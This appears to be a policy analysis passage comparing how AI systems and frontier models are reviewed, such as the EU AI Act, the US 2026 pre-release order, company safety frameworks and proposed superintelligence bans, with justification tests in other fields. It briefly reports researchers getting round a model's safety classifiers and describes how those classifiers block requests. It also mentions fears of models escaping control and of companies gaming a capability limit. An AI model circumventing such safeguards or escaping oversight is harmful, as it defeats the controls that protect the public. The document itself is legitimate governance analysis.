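So far, no high-risk system has had to pass any of these tests. The European Union postponed the duties for Annex III uses, including the fundamental rights assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Its lawmakers said that technical standards and national regulators were not ready, so keeping the original date would have cost companies more than was justified.

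Many older systems will be exempt for longer. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements until its provider significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. A welfare office could therefore use an older system for more than two and a half years after the rules start to apply without the provider having judged its residual risk under Article 9.

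Some people criticise the delay because they want stricter review, but Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises it because the demands on high-risk systems are already excessive. Raposo calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" because they delayed the requirements without fixing the overregulation. Both complaints could be right, since a company can face a lot of paperwork about how it built a hiring tool without ever having to explain why anyone needs it.

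Most of the AI Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025, so for now they are the main part of the Act under which a regulator can stop a use outright.

### Data protection and the purpose the organisation chose

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to AI systems that use personal data. It requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. "Processing" covers almost anything one can do with data, including collecting and scoring it. The controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, writes the assessment itself.

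Unlike Article 27 of the AI Act, Article 35 of the GDPR requires the controller to assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. But the controller assesses necessity "in relation to the purposes", which it also chooses. Those purposes must be specific and legitimate, which rules out some aims. Within that limit, the controller can decide what it wants and then ask whether it needs the data to get it.

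A French case shows that the test can still stop a project. In December 2018 the regional council of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur approved a trial of facial recognition gates at two high schools, one in Nice and one in Marseille. The gates would admit pupils who had agreed to take part, and the region wanted them to make entry safer and quicker. It sent its impact assessment to the CNIL, the French data protection regulator. In October 2019 the CNIL concluded that the trial could not lawfully go ahead, because the schools could achieve the same aims by far less intrusive means, such as badge checks. The administrative court in Marseille annulled the council's decision in February 2020. It also held that the pupils had not consented freely, since they were under the authority of the schools that would run the gates.

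The CNIL accepted safety and speed as the aims, compared two ways to achieve them, and rejected facial recognition. It did not have to decide whether schools should control their entrances more tightly. In this case, a narrow test was enough to end the whole project because the other method was familiar and obviously adequate.

The gates would have been harder to refuse if the region had described its purpose as finding out how well facial recognition works at a school entrance, because badges can't serve that purpose. A data protection regulator can ask whether such a purpose is legitimate, but that is more contentious than arguing that badges would suffice. Similarly, a welfare office that wants to rank thousands of applications within minutes may find that no less intrusive method is fast enough, although it could have chosen to allow more time. In American environmental review, too, a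 narrowly stated purpose can rule out the alternatives.

If an assessment shows that a high risk would remain despite the controller's safeguards, the controller must consult the regulator before it starts the processing. The regulator can give advice, order changes, or ban the processing temporarily or permanently. It can also ban unlawful processing that is already under way, whether or not anybody consulted it. But it cannot prohibit a lawful, necessary and proportionate system on the grounds that the city should have spent the money on caseworkers.

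The duty to consult depends on the controller's own estimate of the remaining risk. An optimistic controller can conclude, even in good faith, that its safeguards are enough and never contact the regulator. The GDPR does not require controllers to publish the assessment, so objectors may not find out until the system is running.

### Governments that review their own systems

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a system to make or support administrative decisions. The assessment is a scored online questionnaire, and some of its questions come close to addressing whether a system should exist. A department must explain why it wants automation, whether it considered non-automated processes, and what would happen if it took no action.

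The score then determines what the department must do. A raw score of up to 25% of the maximum puts a system at level I, up to 50% at level II, up to 75% at level III and anything above that at level IV. If the department earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards, the questionnaire deducts 15% from the raw score. Under the 2019 directive, a system at level III needed approval from the department's most senior official and one at level IV needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, while systems at levels I and II needed neither approval.

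Good safeguards can therefore remove the requirement for senior approval. A system with a raw score of 56% starts at level III, but enough safeguard points bring its score below 50% and move it to level II, where that approval is not required. Rewarding careful design this way makes sense if the worry is that the system will make mistakes, but safeguards do not address the worry that the department should not automate these decisions at all.

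An official can refuse to approve a system, and the directive requires departments to publish their results, which makes their stated reasons for automation public. But the official can also approve the system regardless of the department's answers about alternatives. As in federal environmental review in the United States, a department must consider doing nothing but does not have to show that its project is better.

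The Dutch assessment starts with whether a system should exist. A team at Utrecht University developed it for the interior ministry, which published it in 2021 after a scandal in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. It guides a public body's lawyers, data specialists and managers through a four-part discussion. They begin with why they want an algorithm, what problem it should solve, which public values are at stake and what legal basis they have. They then discuss the data and the model, and after that how staff will use the results. In the last part, they identify the fundamental rights the algorithm affects and ask whether a less harmful method would work and whether the goal justifies the harm.

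This instrument deals with warrant more directly than the others in the table. It also covers warrant first, when a team that has not yet built anything can drop the idea easily and has no accuracy figures to defend. But the assessment is a structured conversation among people who work for the body that wants the algorithm. No outsider has a veto, and a team can write down a weak reason and carry on. In 2022 the Dutch parliament asked the government to make the assessment compulsory, which would ensure that the conversation takes place but would not give anyone the power to end the project.

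A court had meanwhile stopped SyRI, a Dutch system that no internal review had stopped. SyRI combined data from many public bodies to flag people for investigation over welfare and tax fraud. In February 2020, years after officials first used it, the district court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind it violated the right to private life. The judges accepted the system's purpose, but found the legislation too opaque to strike a fair balance between that right and the fight against fraud.

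The White House budget office set rules for US federal agencies' use of AI in an April 2025 memorandum. AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment that states the system's purpose and expected benefit. The agency must also monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet these minimum practices.

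A duty to stop using a system is unusual, since the Canadian and Dutch questionnaires mostly concern systems that have not yet launched. But the duty applies when a required practice is missing. An agency that has tested its system, written the assessment and trained its staff does not have to stop, however weak its reason for wanting the system. The agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement, for instance if meeting it would seriously impede critical operations. The agency must report its waivers to the budget office.

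An earlier memorandum, from March 2024, directed agencies to use AI only if its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks. This tested whether a system was warranted, but the agency that wanted the system would have applied the test.

As with environmental reviews, it is hard to tell how often these reviews end a project, because a plan that a team drops early may not be recorded anywhere. The refusals that are easy to find, such as those of the school gates and SyRI, came from a regulator and courts, which had no stake in the systems.

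## Who decides whether a frontier model is released

The legal reviews of AI described so far mostly judge a particular use, such as scoring welfare claimants. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, has no single use, so a reviewer has to consider what many different people might do with it. In the United States, the company that built the model normally decides whether to release it. In June 2026 the federal government created a voluntary pre-release review, and ten days later it used a different law to push two models off the market.

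### The review created in June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after postponing an earlier draft in May. He disliked parts of that draft and, CBS News reported, did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead" over China. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

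Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers can ask whether a model they are still building counts. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other "trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, who get early access partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

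The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though some news reports describe them as the period before public release. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the public usually gets a model after those partners do, so the delay before public release can be longer than 30 days.

The order covers a narrow set of dangers, so a model does not become a covered model because it could help someone make a pathogen or would put a million clerks out of work. The review also sets no standard that a model must meet to pass. Section 3(c) rules out reading the order's provisions on frontier models as authority for a mandatory licence or permit, so a developer can skip the review, or ignore what officials tell it afterwards, without breaking any rule in the order.

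*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order rejects an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, while building the benchmark such a regulator would need. This is partly right, since the benchmark would let a regulator measure one danger, but the FDA also evaluates whether a drug works, and the order provides no comparable test of a model's benefits.

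### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day officials went through it with companies including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it.

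Outsiders know about the contents of Trump's AI framework mainly from leaks. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used the model. Officials from several parts of the government would take part.

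The framework reportedly excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can withdraw a closed model after release, as Anthropic did in June, but cannot recall copies of an open one. If reviewers could examine only one kind of model before release, open models would be the better choice.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). More than two dozen organisations from the left and right separately asked for the framework to be published (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Some critics worry that secret rules give the firms that know them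 a head start.

On 30 October the government refused to release any records on its AI testing framework, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of the withheld records, which includes the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, and 28 messages to AI labs naming the partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government cited a draft executive order from 24 May as the framework's legal authority, but withheld that too. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

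Some secrecy is reasonable. Publishing a test of hacking ability could help attackers or let developers train their models to do well on it, and the government says the lists of partners come from companies' confidential customer lists. But those reasons do not obviously justify withholding the rules on who reviews a model and what happens if the reviewers have concerns. Unless those rules are published, the public cannot tell whether anyone in the government claims the power to block a release.

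### Stopping a release without a licence

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both for everyone.

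The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the method exposed little new, because several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities. In the one case where Fable had also shown how to exploit a vulnerability, every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the method in over 99% of cases, and Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June.

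Anthropic used what people could already do with other models as its baseline. That is a sensible way to judge one leak in one model's safeguards, but it works less well as a general test for releases, because each model that passes raises the baseline for the next. A series of small increases can then add up to a large one that nobody approved.

The legal basis for the order was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had previously treated remote access to software as outside export law, and that a bill to give it authority over remote access was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

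On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got the go-ahead for a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review became voluntary in name only, since any company asked to wait now knew what had happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion. Just Security, by contrast, argued that courts would quickly block a permit system without a plausible basis in statute.

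Both could be right, because when a company agrees to a request, there is nothing for a court to strike down. But two episodes in one summer are weak evidence of a licensing system, and in both the government restricted access for less than three weeks before relenting. As far as the public record shows, the government was concerned about security throughout.

Anthropic objected to the order, but in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that government should be able to "block unsafe deployments" through a transparent process set out in statute. The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Although either proposal would give the refusal a firmer legal basis, neither would let officials refuse a model that was safe but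 not worth having.

### How companies decide

When the government does not intervene, a company follows its own safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks. Staff test a model for a few dangerous capabilities, and if it crosses a threshold, the company should have matching safeguards in place before release. The companies revise their frameworks often.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership decides and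 can reject that recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and includes harmful manipulation in its list of dangers. When a model reaches one of these levels, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body must accept the safety case before an external launch.

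Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once had the strictest written terms of the three. The company committed to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place, and its chief executive and a designated officer made the final judgment. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate the measures it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from a more demanding set it recommends for the whole industry. *Time* reported that Anthropic would now consider delaying development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

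All three companies allow for changes in response to what their competitors do. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly, judges that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stays more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind says that whether it adopts its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

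A serious argument for these clauses is that if a careful company stops and a careless one carries on, the world gets the dangerous model anyway and the careful company loses its influence over how the industry develops. But the no-action option then becomes a world with a competitor's model instead of a world without the model, and nearly any release looks acceptable by comparison. Each company can also cite the others to justify its own release. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the developer it is responding to limits how far it can relax its safeguards, but safeguards could still decline gradually across the industry.

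The thresholds measure only danger, so a model that crosses none of them can go on sale however little anyone needs it. Companies think about benefits because they have to find customers, but none of the three frameworks requires anyone outside the company to agree that a model is worth its risks. Customers can refuse to buy a model, but that gives no say to patients whose hospital's computers could be attacked with its help.

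### Releasing one model in two forms

A company that finds a model too dangerous for the public can still offer it to selected users. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which again share one underlying model. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable is generally available with strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

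Anthropic explained how such safeguards work when it restored Fable 5 in July. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check what users ask and what the model produces. If a classifier detects a potentially harmful cybersecurity task, it blocks the response, and the request goes to a weaker model. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the classifiers still does not reach the dangerous requests. As a result, programmers doing routine debugging sometimes get the weaker model unnecessarily.

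Under graded access, Anthropic judges the combination of model, safeguards and users more than the model alone, and it can refuse one combination while allowing another. A yes-or-no decision would have either kept Mythos from the people defending power grids or given it to the people attacking them. Graded access is therefore an improvement for dangers that depend on who is using a model.

It also makes an outright refusal less likely, because there is nearly always some group that could use a model safely. It does not address objections to the model's existence. Someone who fears that the model will be stolen, escape its developer's control or make their profession pointless has the same reason to worry regardless of whether the public gets Fable, Mythos or neither.

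### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Larger developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish a report on it, and larger developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.

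The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. The penalty gives the developer's promises some force, but also a reason to promise less. The state cannot refuse a release, and a developer can release a model before an official reads its report.

California's reporting threshold of 10^26 training operations may already be out of date. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train. If Anthropic counts operations the way the law does, California does not require a report on those models.

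New York came closer to a rule that could have stopped a release. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it on condition that lawmakers bring it close to California's law, and the amendments removed the ban. The amended law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, relies on published frameworks and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Even under the original ban, the developer would have judged the risk first, and the attorney general could have gone to court if that judgment was wrong.

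### Proposals to limit what anyone may build

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw AI systems that far surpass people and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Because the ban is categorical, a company could not make a prohibited system legal by offering better safeguards.

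Sanders told the Senate in early December that AI was a "national emergency". Supporters of a ban argue that people might be unable to control a superintelligent system, in which case reviewing it after it was built would be too late. A public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The second condition addresses whether a system should exist more directly than most AI policy proposals do, because the public could turn down a superintelligence that every expert considered safe.

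The title of a 2026 article in the magazine *Reason* states the main complaint against the bill: *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. This problem is hard to avoid, because a ban that applies only to finished superintelligence takes effect too late, but a ban on traits that appear earlier in development covers a larger number of ordinary, useful systems. Casar has since described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

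Other critics worry about competition with China. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that even the June 2026 limits threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals, and a complete ban would do both to a greater degree. This is a strong objection to a ban in one country, but a much weaker one to a ban that both countries could verify.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed an alternative in which AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, from The Next Web, reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The plan is attractive because a limit would stay in place if the evidence about safeguards were unclear. But the test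 would still be whether the companies could control a more capable system, and passing it would let them build that system whether or not anyone else wanted it.

A limit also needs a unit of measurement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that came next. If it assigned two such tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

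Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The last objection is the most worrying because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software without making it better at predicting text. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep building more capable models while their perplexity stayed the same.

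## Reviews in other fields that ask whether a practice is justified

Reviewers in some other fields must judge whether a proposal is justified. A British minister must find that a new use of radiation does more good than harm before anyone may begin it. Canadian ministers decide whether the damage from a mine or a port is in the public interest. Authorities across the European Union weigh the suffering of laboratory animals against what an experiment might achieve. Norway used to keep medicines off the market if its regulators saw no need for them. All of these bodies can reject a proposal entirely, or could in Norway's case, although some hardly ever do.

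| Regime | Test | Unit of review | Comparator | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: ionising radiation | The benefit to individuals or society outweighs the harm to health | A class or type of practice | None required | A minister who does not promote the practice |
| Canada: major projects | Any significant harm within federal responsibility is justified in the public interest | One project | The assessment covers the need for the project and alternatives to it | The environment minister or the cabinet |
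| Norway: medicines, until the mid-1990s | The medicine is medically justified and meets a need | One product | Medicines already on sale | The national medicines regulator |
| EU: animal experiments | The expected outcome justifies the harm to the animals | One research project | Methods that use no animals, fewer animals or gentler procedures | A national or regional authority |

### More good than harm

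Radiation protection rests on three principles from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent group of experts whose advice has shaped the law in many countries. The ICRP's educational website, ICRPaedia, quotes them. Under the first, justification, any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation "should do more good than harm". The second, optimisation, means keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable, given economic and social factors. The third limits the total dose anyone may receive from regulated sources, except as a patient.

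Optimisation applies only to practices that have already been justified. A company therefore cannot defend a pointless use of radiation by showing how small it has made the dose. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems in effect start with optimisation.

The ICRP's first test requires only that a practice have a positive net benefit. The ICRP considers the search for the best available alternative to be "beyond the responsibility of radiological protection authorities", because radiation is sometimes a small part of what is at stake and a full comparison would include matters on which these authorities have no special knowledge. A practice with a benefit of 10 and a harm of 9 therefore passes, even if another method would bring the same benefit with a harm of 1.

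In Britain, *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* forbid anyone to carry out a new class or type of practice until the government has found it justified. The original version required a practice to be justified by its benefits "in relation to the health detriment it may cause". Since 2018 the regulations have explicitly required the benefits to outweigh that detriment. They also ban some practices outright, including adding radioactive substances to toys and jewellery.

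The UK government's guidance on the regulations (2019) makes applicants responsible for supplying enough information for a decision, and advises them to apply before they have spent much money. Applicants must assess the practice's economic, social and environmental effects as well as its effects on health, but do not have to compare it with alternatives. According to the guidance, weighing these effects against each other is likely to be subjective in most cases. The minister who decides must be separate from anyone promoting the practice, and since 2020 the environment secretary, not the energy secretary, has made the decisions on nuclear power.

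Ministers review classes of practice, so they can consider the practice that many separate systems share, which Amsterdam's reviewers never did. The drawback is that one approval covers every later use in the class. Practices carried out in Britain before 6 February 2018 also continue without an application. The government can review an old practice if important new evidence appears, including evidence about alternative techniques, and anyone may ask it to. In 2006, Greenpeace asked for a review of the transport of spent nuclear fuel by road and rail. Ten months later, officials ruled that this was an existing practice.

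### A reactor and a gas meter

Ministers have approved five practices under the 2004 regulations, and four of them are nuclear reactors. The latest is a small modular reactor designed by Rolls-Royce. The environment secretary, Emma Reynolds, found it justified on 13 March 2026 (UK government, 2026), after the Nuclear Industry Association, a trade body, applied in July 2024.

The benefits Reynolds counted were low-carbon electricity, a steady supply to complement wind and solar power, and jobs, including up to 3,000 on site at the peak of the first project. In its decision document, the UK government weighed these against radiation, accidents, waste and environmental damage. The members of the public most exposed to the reactor should receive less than 0.3 millisieverts a year from it, while the average person already receives 2.6, mostly from natural sources. A large nuclear accident in Britain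 could cost tens of billions of pounds, but the government considered the risk low because of the reactor's design and regulatory oversight.

The decision sets no limit on how many of these reactors companies may build at one site, on the grounds that several units only scale up the benefits and harms of one. This is true only if each new reactor does as much good as the last. If the first replaced a gas-fired power station and the tenth replaced a wind farm, the tenth would reduce carbon emissions much less.

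Reynolds also reached her conclusion without knowing what the electricity would cost. When a peer asked about this in July 2026, the minister replied that cost-effectiveness was a matter for separate energy policy decisions, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Justification Decision (Generation of Power by the RR SMR) Regulations 2026* (2026). The public had little chance to comment on the overall balance. A consultation drew 50 responses, but its three questions were whether the reactor was a new class of practice, whether the definition was suitable and whether the application contained enough information. The government had expected to consult again on its proposed decision but decided not to because it thought the evidence was clear.

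By then the state had a strong interest in the outcome. It had awarded the design a grant of up to £210 million in 2021, and a state-owned company had chosen it as the preferred bidder for Britain's first small modular reactors. Separating the minister who decides from the minister who promotes nuclear power is a useful precaution, but both belong to a government that wants the reactors. In the government's defence, its support for nuclear power was published policy, and Parliament still had to approve the decision, which it did in July.

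Ministers have refused only one application under the regulations. In January 2012 the technology company Sentec applied to put a radioactive source, of the kind used in many smoke detectors, into household gas meters. The source would ionise the gas, and the meter would measure the flow by detecting the ions downstream. The Department of Energy and Climate Change (2013) expected doses in normal use to be very low. But its advisers worried that mercury in the gas supply might damage the material around the source and let it leak unnoticed for years. Sentec had theoretical evidence that the risk was low, but no directly applicable tests.

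The energy secretary refused to approve the gas meter because he could not be confident that the benefits would outweigh the possible harm. He would probably have approved it on the same evidence if the burden of proof had been on the objectors. He also noted that radiation regulators would have little oversight once the meters were in people's homes. Sentec had pointed out that many homes already had smoke detectors with this kind of radioactive source, but people choose their own smoke detectors, while energy suppliers usually choose the gas meter.

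Sentec had also cited the general benefits of smart meters, such as showing customers how much gas they are using. The department gave the radioactive source little credit for these, since smart meters can measure gas in other ways. It counted only what this source might add, mainly a cheaper and longer-lasting meter. So the department did compare the source with alternatives, although the guidance does not require it to. The government was less strict with the reactor. It credited the reactor with low-carbon electricity, which wind farms also produce. By the gas-meter reasoning, it should have counted only the reactor's advantages over other low-carbon sources. The reactor might well have passed anyway, because wind farms cannot supply power on demand.

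Officials and the nuclear industry complain instead that the test is redundant. In the UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, an independent taskforce argued that justification adds up to two years of work and covers issues that other regulators later examine in more detail. It thought it implausible that a reactor with planning permission and a nuclear site licence could then fail the test. It also objected to reviewing reactors design by design, since the maker of a new CT scanner does not have to prove that medical imaging is worthwhile. The taskforce recommended that planning permission, a site licence or completion of the second stage of the regulators' design assessment should count as justification.

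The complaint about reviewing each design is persuasive, at least for reactors of the same basic type. The recommendation is more troubling, because approval of how someone will build and run a reactor would then be treated as a finding that it does more good than harm. In *Rolls‑Royce SMR receives positive justification decision*, Truman explains that the government agreed with the recommendation's intent but chose a narrower first step, a single application covering all light water reactors. That would at least keep the question of whether reactors are justified, at a sensible level of generality.

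### A public-interest decision in Canada

Canada's *Impact Assessment Act* (2019) applies to large projects such as mines, ports and power plants. West Coast Environmental Law (2024), a legal advocacy group, says that about a dozen projects go through an assessment each year, and complains that thousands of others that affect the environment do not. The assessment must cover the project's purpose, the need for it, alternatives to it, and alternative ways of carrying it out. For a proposed mine, digging a smaller pit would be an alternative way of carrying out the project, while meeting the same need without a mine would be an alternative to the project. The assessors report to the environment minister, who either makes the decision or refers it to the cabinet.

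The factors that must guide the final decision do not include need or alternatives. The first factor is the effect on Indigenous groups and their constitutional rights, and the others concern Canada's environmental commitments and sustainability. Ministers must base the decision on the assessment report, so they will see the evidence about need, but they do not have to refuse a project that is not needed.

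The best-known recent refusal concerned Grassy Mountain, an open-pit coal mine that Benga Mining proposed in the Rocky Mountains of south-western Alberta. It would have produced up to 4.5 million tonnes of steelmaking coal a year. A joint federal and provincial panel reported in June 2021 that the mine was likely to cause significant harm to water quality and to the westslope cutthroat trout, a threatened species. The company expected to capture most of the selenium that would wash out of the waste rock, but the panel did not think it had shown that its methods would work. The panel judged the economic benefits low to moderate and not enough to outweigh the harm.

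The panel, acting as Alberta's energy regulator, refused the provincial applications itself. The federal government also refused the mine in August 2021. In 2022 it refused a liquefied natural gas plant in Quebec and a second coal mine, in British Columbia. Three refusals in under two years is a lot for a system that handles so few projects. All three decisions were made under a 2012 law that asked whether significant harm was "justified in the circumstances", so they are better evidence about ministers' willingness to refuse than about the wording of the present Act.

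In October 2023 the Supreme Court of Canada held that the main part of the 2019 Act was unconstitutional, partly because considerations outside federal responsibility could drive the public-interest decision. According to a commentary on Mondaq, the government could deny a project as a whole, not only because of its effects within federal jurisdiction. This is a serious fault in Canada's federal system, because the provinces have their own authority over most mines. The ruling also shows that a broad public-interest test can be struck down if it goes beyond the legal powers of the body that applies it.

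Parliament amended the Act in June 2024 but kept the list of subjects for the assessment, as Lindgren notes, so assessors still study need and alternatives. The decision now has two steps, according to another Mondaq commentary. Ministers first decide whether the harmful federal effects are likely to be significant after mitigation. If they are, ministers then consider whether the public interest justifies them; otherwise, the project goes ahead. A useless project with minor effects will therefore pass, which is easy to defend when a company is risking its own money but harder when a public body is spending other people's money.

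Under the Building Canada Act of June 2025, the cabinet can now decide whether a project should go ahead before the detailed evidence about harm has come in. Once the cabinet lists a project as being in the national interest, the law treats the findings needed for federal permits as if officials had already made them in the project's favour. The remaining work is mostly about setting conditions.

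### Medicines that nobody needed

From the interwar period until the mid-1990s, Norway had a "need clause" for new medicines. To register one, a company had to show not only that it was safe and effective, but also that it was medically justified and met a need. Regulators compared it with the products already on sale, so they could reject a drug that was as good as three existing ones because a fourth wasn't needed. That drug would have passed the ICRP's test, since it would also do more good than harm.

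Norwegian regulators generally used the clause to refuse antibiotics that combined two drugs in fixed proportions. They reasoned that a doctor could prescribe either drug alone, at the dose the patient needed, and that unnecessary use of antibiotics encourages resistance. Manufacturers promoted these combinations heavily in the 1950s, and American doctors prescribed them in large numbers. The US Food and Drug Administration later came to much the same view as the Norwegian regulators, and in 1970 it forced Panalba, one of the most popular combinations, off the market after years of sales and a court fight.

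There is no good count of how many applications failed on need alone, but the clause clearly affected the market. Norway had noticeably fewer near-copies of existing drugs than most of its neighbours. In the 1980s it had roughly 2,000 medicinal products on sale, while West Germany had tens of thousands. That comparison exaggerates the clause's effect, because the German figure included many herbal remedies and counted different strengths of one drug separately, and because a small country attracts fewer applications.

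The clause had drawbacks, since a patient who cannot tolerate one drug may do well on a close relative of it, and competing products can bring prices down. Norway dropped it for a different reason, however. The country joined the European Economic Area in 1994 and had to adopt EU medicines law, which allowed regulators to refuse a drug only over its quality, safety or efficacy. Refusing a drug because patients already had enough of that kind would have been a barrier to trade. Norwegian authorities now consider whether a medicine is worth having mainly when deciding whether the public health system should pay for it. A company can still sell a drug that fails that test to anyone willing to buy it.

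### Harm to animals and expected benefit

Since 2013, EU Directive 2010/63 has required researchers to get a project authorised before they use live vertebrates, or cephalopods such as octopuses, in experiments that may cause pain or distress. The authorising body first checks whether the researchers could replace the animals, use fewer of them or cause less suffering. It then does a harm-benefit analysis to decide whether the expected outcome justifies the harm, "taking into account ethical considerations". An authorisation lasts up to five years.

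On paper, this is one of the clearest tests of whether a practice is justified, but authorities seldom refuse applications. Where member states publish figures, outright refusals usually make up a few per cent of applications or fewer. This is partly because the benefit is knowledge that nobody has yet. The applicant is often the person best placed to say what the experiment might reveal, so an official who doubts it has to argue with a specialist about the future of the specialist's own field. American ethics boards face the same difficulty when they weigh the importance of the knowledge a study might produce. The harm to the animals is easier to estimate, but there is no common unit for comparing it with the benefit.

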